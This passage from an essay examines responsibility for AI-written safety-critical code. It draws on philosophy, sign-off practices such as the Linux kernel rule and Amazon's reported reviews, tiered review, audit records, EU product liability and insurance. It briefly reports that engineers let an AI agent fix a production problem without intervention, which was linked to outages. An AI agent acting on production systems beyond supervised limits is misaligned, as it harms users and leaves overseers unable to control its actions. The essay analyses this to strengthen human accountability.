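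Hardwig wrote about belief, and noticed only at the end that his conclusions threaten individual responsibility. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a minimum that somebody must understand before people can be responsible for what a machine does. Their account, written mainly about weapons but meant to apply more widely, has two conditions.

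The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. They give the example of a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background. Overspeed software with a broken sensor has a similar defect, because it responds to a reading of zero rather than to the rotor's actual speed.

The second condition, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also call tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, the system's capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be at least in a position to understand that people may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility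 but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is properly responsible in this case because no one meets both requirements.

This requires much less of Marian than following the proof. She has to know what the software will and won't do on a real turbine, and accept that she will answer for it. But the condition is rather too easy to meet, because a signer who left the files unopened on her desk was still "in a position to understand" them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly fix this with the example of a pilot, who has a duty to check before take-off, or have others check, that his systems will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this duty and an automatic system later locks him into a collision, he may be to blame. But if an engineer or mechanic he depended on failed him, the responsibility may be theirs.

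### Paying without being to blame

One can also accept the argument and still compensate the victims. Under strict liability, a person or company pays for a harm despite taking reasonable care, as the dog owner does when a courier leaves his gate open. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge and intention. Where strict liability applies, the limits of what Marian could have known are therefore no defence.

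Vicarious liability is less useful when an AI system makes the mistake, because it holds one party liable for another's wrong. If Marian approves the software carelessly, her employer may have to pay for her carelessness. If she and her colleagues were all careful, no employee has done anything wrong, and a court would have to treat the AI system as an employee before it could hold the employer vicariously liable. The forms of strict liability found in product liability law are attractive partly because they avoid this difficulty.

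Matthias would object that it is unjust to hold people responsible for a machine they could not control, and he mostly did not distinguish moral responsibility from liability. Yet he observed that society spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. How unjust strict liability is depends on who has to pay. Taking Marian's house because of an error that no engineer could have found would be harsh. Charging the manufacturer would be much less harsh, since it saved money by using AI and could have bought insurance. The charge need not imply that anyone there behaved badly.

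Another objection is that payment may replace explanation. An insurer could settle with the families within months, the manufacturer could keep treating occasional passenger deaths as a business expense, and anyone who had been careless would never have to admit it. Supporters of strict liability can reply that insurers raise premiums for companies that keep having accidents, and that paying does not excuse anyone from answering questions. Both replies are fair, but they imply that liability supplements blame and is most useful when nobody is at fault.

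People can also take responsibility for something that was not their fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a related idea from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who held that a person is responsible only if she has "taken responsibility" for the way she makes decisions. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. Similarly, if Marian knowingly bases her approval on the checker's verdict, she cannot later say that the decision was the checker's.

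But a person cannot become guilty by volunteering. If a man offers to take the blame for a window his friend broke, the owner may let him pay for the glass, but he still did not break it. Marian can promise to explain, correct mistakes and even pay, and these promises are worth having, but they do not make her culpable for a fault she could not have found.

### Three failures of the overspeed software

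The four answers lead to fairly similar verdicts on particular accidents. The table applies them to three. In the first, nobody specified what the software should do when a sensor fails. In the second, an undiscovered bug in the proof checker let through a false theorem, which hid an error in the code. In the third, the signer opened none of the files.

| Answer | No requirement for sensor failure | Unknown bug in the checker | Signer read nothing |
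|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the argument | No gap, because people approved the specification; blame may fall too heavily on the signer | A gap, and the signer may become a crumple zone | No gap, because she knew that she had not read it |
| Blame the decision to sign | She is to blame if she should have asked | She is not to blame if she took reasonable precautions | She is to blame |
| Rely on others' understanding | She is to blame unless she had good reason to think that someone had dealt with it | She is not to blame, because her trust was reasonable | Depends on who else read it |
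| Use liability instead | The manufacturer pays | The manufacturer pays | The manufacturer pays |

The argument from ignorance is weakest in the first case. Marian could not follow the proof, but she could read a 200-line specification and ask what happens when the sensor reads zero. The second step is false here because the fault is in a part of the work she can understand. She may still share the blame with others. The engineers who approved the specification should have noticed the fault too. If the sensor engineer understood the danger but left it to others, while Marian accepted responsibility without recognizing it, neither satisfied both parts of the tracing condition.

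The checker bug is the best case for the argument. Suppose Marian looked for known bugs, had a second checker confirm the proof, and read the code without spotting the error. Reviewers miss many faults even when they work at a sensible pace, so missing this one does not show that she was careless. The checker's developers may have been just as careful. There may then be nobody to blame, and the victims could get money only through liability. Marian would be at fault, however, if the bug had been public for three weeks and she had not looked for it. She could have avoided it without understanding it, by asking the specialist to run a corrected version.

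The argument does little to excuse a signer who read nothing, because she could tell without knowing any logic that she had not opened the files. But if the checker bug caused the accident, she would probably have missed the error even if she had read everything. In that case she resembles a drunk driver who hits a child that no sober driver could have avoided. She deserves blame for signing, but much less clearly for the deaths. A regulator could reasonably end her appointment for the false approval even if no one had been hurt.

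The answers differ most on a signer who read nothing but had good reason to trust people who did. Suppose three excellent engineers each studied the whole package and told Marian that it complied. On Hardwig's account, she would be justified in believing them, probably more so than if she had read the files alone in a hurry. The form's statement that the data "have been examined" might also be true. But she would have broken the FAA's rule that she must understand the data, and if an investigator asked her what happens when a sensor fails, she would have to refer him to the engineers.

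## Ways to arrange sign-off when no person wrote the code

If the signer who trusted three colleagues had named them in her signed statement, an investigator would know whom to ask about the sensor, and nobody would have thought that she had studied it herself. Naming colleagues is one of several ways to arrange sign-off for AI-written software. The arrangements differ in what a person signs, what she must understand, who pays after an accident and how they can fail.

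### Narrowing the statement

An engineer can limit her signature to what she examined, as a DER does when she approves "software aspects only". Suppose the overspeed software protects a power station's turbine, and Ruth, the licensed engineer who directed the work, signs this statement:

> An AI system wrote source code revision F and its proof under my direction. I read specification revision C, all of the code, and the main theorem with its definitions, assumptions and axioms. I did not read the proof, but two independent checkers accepted it. I watched the installed controller shut the turbine down at 3,350 revolutions per minute, and again with one speed sensor disconnected. I relied on Hugh Barlow for the limit of 3,300 and on Irene Falk for the claim that readings stay within 20 of the true speed. The proof does not cover the compiler, the start-up routine or the sensor driver, which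 I only tested. In my judgement the software is safe for this turbine model if the operator tests both sensors every six months. This statement does not apply to later revisions.

Ruth has to understand everything she lists as read, and be able to explain why she trusted Barlow and Falk.

The sentence about safety matters most to the plant operator. Without it, the statement would help him little more than the caveat on a record drawing. A manufacturer under pressure could also keep narrowing the statement until it covered only the checkers' verdict, much as the scope of the Florida bridge review left out the joint that failed.

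A narrow statement cannot reduce what a regulator requires. A DER who wrote that she had not read the proof might be admitting that she did not understand the evidence, and in North Carolina it would still matter whether Ruth could reproduce the AI system's output. Honest signers therefore take a risk that vague ones avoid, unless the regulator has agreed beforehand to let them rely on a checker.

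### Dividing the signature

Barlow and Falk could also each sign for their own part. One engineer would sign for the specification, another for the evidence that the software meets it, and a senior manager would accept the remaining risk. North Carolina already allows something similar for drawings.

The engineer who signs for the specification has to know the turbine, including how fast the rotor can safely spin and what should happen when a sensor breaks. The person who signs for the evidence has to know what the theorem covers and which tests cover the rest. The manager needs less technical knowledge, but must know what could still go wrong and how often, and have the authority to stop the sale.

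Suppose the engineers tell her that both sensors will fail together, unnoticed, about once in 10 million hours of running. The company has sold 200 turbines that each run 8,000 hours a year, or 1.6 million hours a year between them, so she should expect such a failure about once every six years. It would be dangerous only if the turbine also ran too fast before anyone noticed. She can decide whether to accept that risk or pay for a third sensor without reading any code.

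Each signer may assume that another has dealt with a problem, as at the Hyatt Regency. Kamalı and colleagues borrow the phrase "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of placing responsibility when people and AI tools share the work. A manufacturer could reduce this risk by requiring that anything one signer relies on appear in another's list of things examined. If the evidence signer relies on sensor readings being within 20 revolutions per minute of the true speed, and nobody lists the sensors as examined, the software is not ready for release.

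A clerk who knew nothing about turbines could make this comparison, but it would not reveal a hazard nobody had written down, such as the larger wheels in Joan's train example.

Dividing sign-off among several people does not necessarily divide the liability. An injured person may sue whichever signer was careless, or her employer, and the contracts between the companies may determine who ultimately pays. The manager's signature needs particular care because she probably also has a sales target. The two engineers should be able to refuse to sign without her permission.

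### The Linux kernel's rule

Each change to the Linux kernel carries a "Signed-off-by" line. By adding it, the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that she has the right to submit the code under its licence. The kernel documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding the line because "only humans can legally certify" the certificate. The person who submits AI-written code must review all of it, ensure that it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it.

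The rule came out of a 2025 summit of kernel maintainers, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The maintainers insisted on human accountability, required contributors to disclose their tools, and did not welcome purely machine-generated submissions. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written consensus, promised to draft one but did not commit to enforcing it. Under the kernel documentation released with Linux 7.0, contributors should also add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version.

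The certificate concerns where the code came from, so it would be valid even if the program crashed. Any assurance about quality comes from the duty to review, but the sign-off line looks the same whether the contributor spent a week or a minute on the code. The rule is also easier to follow for a short correction than for 12,000 lines of overspeed software.

Ellen did not see the package until it was finished, so she could comply with this rule more easily than with North Carolina's. It requires her to review the code but not to have directed its development. The maintainers would probably still not have welcomed the overspeed package, because the prompter made none of the choices in it.

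Many programmers seem comfortable with this division of labour. In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) drew up guidelines from the answers of 860 Microsoft developers, then tested them a year later on 258 developers at Microsoft, GitHub and the drug company Pfizer. The developers described giving AI work that they could verify while keeping judgement and accountability for themselves. About 89% of the ratings favoured adopting the guidelines, although Choudhuri and colleagues warn that people may endorse advice they would not keep following. They also point out that code review assumes contributors understand what they submit, and someone who has only skimmed her AI tool's output does not meet that assumption.

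Another part of the kernel's instructions would suit safety-critical work. An AI assistant that finds a possible bug must try to trigger it before reporting it, must state what it could not build or test, and must never be the one to send the report. If an AI system had to list the untested parts of the overspeed software, Ruth would know where to begin, though she should not assume the list was complete.

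A volunteer who signs off a faulty kernel change will rarely have to pay for the damage. A manufacturer that builds the kernel into a turbine controller is more likely to have to pay, because it sells the controller.

### Senior approval at Amazon

A company can require a more experienced engineer to approve AI-assisted work. In March 2026 several outlets reported that Amazon had done so, but the company denied it.

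*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. According to the Financial Times, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting that was to discuss it. The Decoder, which also drew on the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for every AI-assisted change.

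Amazon called the claim about new approval requirements false. It said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) also quoted Amazon as saying that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off.

There is better evidence that Amazon temporarily tightened its rules in general. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports, citing internal documents, that Amazon added "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 critical retail systems. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, dated the run of incidents to the third quarter of 2025. These reports don't show whether senior approval makes AI-assisted code safer, because it is doubtful that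 Amazon ever required it.

If Amazon's account is right, a rule about AI-written code would not have applied to the incident, because the engineer took bad advice and acted on it himself. Amazon also said that its systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have, which more approvals would not fix. A turbine manufacturer can limit the damage from a mistake by fitting a separate mechanical device that shuts the machine down even if the software does nothing.

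Amazon did confirm a different rule, which makes peer review mandatory for production access, meaning access to systems that customers are using. It introduced the rule after an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, that reports linked to its AI coding tool Kiro. According to The Stack, an employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent fix a problem "without intervention", and that there had been two such outages. Amazon denied that a second event affected AWS, and discussed misconfigured access controls in its reply. The rule depends on how much harm an action could do rather than on who wrote the code, so engineers cannot avoid it by not mentioning that they used AI.

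A senior approver needs enough time and understanding to find what the junior engineer missed in a change. Suppose she approves changes for eight colleagues who work at the pace that He and colleagues measured at the company that doubled its output. They would send her about 350 changes a month, totaling roughly 21,600 lines. At 150 lines an hour, reading them would take 144 hours, nearly a full month's work. She would soon have to either delay her colleagues or approve changes she had not read.

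### Matching the review to the risk

Careful review is more practical if engineers reserve it for the code that could do the most harm. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes three levels of review for regulated industries such as banking. At the strictest level, the AI system stops before it writes anything, and a person reviews its proposed approach. A person then reviews all the evidence before release and signs an authorization. At the middle level, the AI system writes and tests the code, and a person approves its release. The lightest level relies on automatic tests and monitoring.

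Rules assign each task a level of review based on whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function, how directly the code affects customers, whether the company can undo a mistake, and how sensitive the data are. In Kang's invented bank, a change to the threshold for approving loans gets the strictest review, and a new field in an internal log gets the lightest. The overspeed function would clearly get the strictest review.

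Under Kang's published procedure, raising a task's risk can reduce its oversight, although Kang claims to prove that it never does. The procedure checks its conditions in order and stops at the first one that applies. Suppose a module smooths the speed readings and passes them straight to the overspeed function. It gets the strictest review because it feeds a critical function directly. If engineers also have the module show its readings on the customer's screen, the procedure classes it as directly customer-facing before reaching the condition about critical functions, so the module gets only the middle level of review.

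The same ordering undermines the rule that uncertain cases go to the strictest level, because a customer-facing task never reaches the check for uncertainty. Moving these checks earlier would fix both faults. The faults are still a useful warning, because a manufacturer could trust the word "theorem" here as easily as a signer could trust it on the overspeed proof.

Under Kang's rules, a company may move a type of task to a lighter level after 20 releases in a row without problems, if reviewers rejected fewer than 5% and a compliance team agrees. Twenty is a small number, because even if one release in ten had a visible fault, the chance of 20 clean ones in a row would be about 12%. A fault that appears only when a sensor breaks might stay hidden much longer. Kang tries to catch reviewers who approve everything unread by tracking how long they spend and how often they change anything.

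Kang estimates that a company would keep between 84% and 97% of the speed it gains from AI coding. The estimate comes from a productivity model rather than a trial. Kang's other tests compare the framework with published regulations and rival proposals, and these comparisons are not evidence that graded review catches more faults. A turbine manufacturer would save less time than a bank, because faults in a larger share of its code could kill someone.

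### Records of who checked what

Kang's strictest level records the reviewer's name, the times of the review, her reasons and any changes she made. Ordinary programming records contain much less. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examined 121 items of documentation and policy for AI coding tools and the platforms they work on. It divided the work into nine events, from assigning a task to releasing the code. For each event, it examined who may act, who did act, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

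One study found that suppliers' terms make the user responsible for checking AI output, but no record in the documents it collected shows that the user did so. An approval shows that somebody with authority pressed a button. GitHub's audit log records that a reviewer submitted a review, but not whether the reviewer approved the change. The terms for Cursor, an AI coding tool, make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, while its documentation describes a product that evaluates code and records the result as an approval. A later investigator could find that approval and wrongly conclude that a person had reviewed the code.

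Farrag and Saber ask separately whether a tool forces a check to happen and whether a person does the checking. A company might truthfully report that all its code undergoes a compulsory review before release, even if every reviewer is an AI system. Software that certifies where a program came from does not solve this problem, because it shows only that a named account carried out a step, not that anyone reviewed the change.

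The study examined only documents, so it does not show what programmers do or whether better records prevent accidents. Nobody had peer reviewed it by September 2026. A second person independently classified the checking mechanisms and mostly agreed with the first classification. But when other readers tested eight of the study's claims that something was missing from the documents, they refuted five. The finding about missing records is therefore worth checking against the current documentation before relying on it.

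A better record would include the reviewer's answer to a question that tests whether she understands the code. Before she approves the overspeed software, for example, the system could require her to state what the software does when a sensor reads zero, and store her answer beside her name. She might copy the answer from an AI summary, but an investigator could at least compare it with the code and ask her about it. An engineer who knows which answers matter would have to write the questions.

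### Liability for the manufacturer

None of these arrangements guarantees an injured person any money. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that an injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

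A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and the overspeed software fits that description of a product almost exactly. If the rotor breaks up at 3,500 revolutions per minute because the specification set the limit at 3,600, a valid proof will not help the manufacturer much.

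The directive also deals with software that is hard to understand. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and, if the cost is proportionate, to present it in an easily understandable form. Under such an order, the manufacturer could not hand over 60,000 lines of proof without explaining them. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose what the court orders, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if proving one would be excessively difficult for technical reasons and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may then try to rebut the presumption.

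The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Suppose an unknown bug in the proof checker hid an error in the overspeed code. The manufacturer could argue that nobody knew about the bug, but the victim would have the stronger argument that the defect was in the code, where a careful reader or a better test could have found it. A DER's approval would not be a defence in itself, because the relevant exemption covers only defects that result from complying with legal requirements.

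The manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim, nor can it reduce what it owes by showing that an outsider, such as an independent assessor, also made a mistake. The directive makes manufacturers, importers and some other businesses liable, but not an engineer who merely signs off. She may still face a claim under national negligence law, which the directive does not change.

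It is less clear whether the AI system's supplier would have to pay. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the product's manufacturer, and a lawyer might argue that the supplier produced the code. The supplier would answer that it sold a tool, which the turbine company used to make the component. The supplier's terms probably support this position in a dispute between the two companies. Farrag and Saber describe an earlier study, which found that suppliers of nine AI coding tools made users responsible for correctness.

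People can claim compensation under the rules for death, injury and damage to private property, but not for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so a power company would have to recover the cost of a wrecked turbine hall some other way. The rules also exclude non-commercial open-source software, which protects most volunteers who sign off kernel changes. But a manufacturer that puts such software in its controller is liable for defects in the finished product.

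National laws were also late. Two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as having completed the necessary legislation. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will be able to order disclosure from suppliers and software providers who are not being sued. This could give a victim access to the AI supplier's records, although trade secrets have some protection. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. Those rules could therefore apply to a 2015 turbine if its manufacturer has an AI system rewrite the software.

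Further rules for AI are uncertain. Stanciuc (2026) reported in late October that EU lawmakers were split over whether to bring back separate AI liability legislation (*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

This arrangement works even if nobody understood the software, because it requires no signature. That is also its weakness, since the manufacturer can pay without anyone having checked anything. It may discourage people from being candid, too. Ruth wrote that she had not read the proof. A victim's lawyer could ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose that statement, so the manufacturer's lawyers might prefer her to write less. But without a record of what its engineers examined, the manufacturer would find it much harder to persuade a court that the product was safe.

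### Insurance

Professional liability insurance pays for claims that an engineer was negligent, so Ruth needs to know whether hers covers work that an AI system produced. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) drew on 21 interviews with people in and around engineering firms, including insurers and lawyers. The interviewees agreed that licensed engineers remain responsible for engineering decisions however they use AI. This suggests that a victim would sue Ruth, but it doesn't show whether her insurer would pay.

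Whether Ruth's insurance would cover her depends on the policy. If it excludes AI-produced work, she would have to pay any claim herself. If it covers only work she has fully reviewed, it might not cover her, because she did not read the proof. If it doesn't mention AI, she and the insurer could argue about coverage after an accident. Before she signs, she should tell the insurer how the AI system wrote the software and ask it to say in writing whether she is covered.

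Manufacturers have to check their product liability cover separately. AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), written for German insurance brokers, warns that the new German law may leave businesses with gaps in their cover and urges brokers to check existing policies. The warning is about the law's wider liability rather than AI in particular, but a manufacturer of AI-written overspeed software could have both problems.

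### The arrangements side by side

A manufacturer can combine most of these arrangements. For example, it could collect three statements, including Ruth's, and store a record of her answers about the sensors, while remaining liable to an injured person in the EU. The table lists the arrangements separately to show what each would contribute.

| Arrangement | What a person signs | What she must understand | Who pays if it fails | Where it breaks |
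|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow statement | An opinion on listed items | Everything she lists as examined, and why she trusts the people she relied on | She or her employer, if she was careless | The dangerous part is outside her list |
| Divided signature | Separate statements on the specification, the evidence and the remaining risk | Her own part, and what it assumes about the others | Depends on who was careless and on the contracts | Nobody examined a shared assumption |
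| Linux kernel's rule | That she may submit the code and takes responsibility for it | She must review all the code, but nobody tests her understanding | Rarely the volunteer; often a company that sells a product containing the code | Her line looks the same if she read nothing |
| Senior approval | Approval of a colleague's change | The change, well enough to find what the colleague missed | Usually the company | Changes arrive faster than she can read them |
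| Review matched to risk | The approach and the release of the riskiest code; only the release at the middle level | Most about the riskiest code, less about the rest | Usually the company | Someone puts dangerous code at too light a level |
| Workflow records | Her own recorded action at each step | Whatever the record asks her to explain | The record changes nothing, but helps to show who was careless | The record shows a click and no understanding |
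| Manufacturer's liability | Nothing | Nothing | The manufacturer, and sometimes an importer or a component's maker | The victim is paid, but nobody has to have checked the software |
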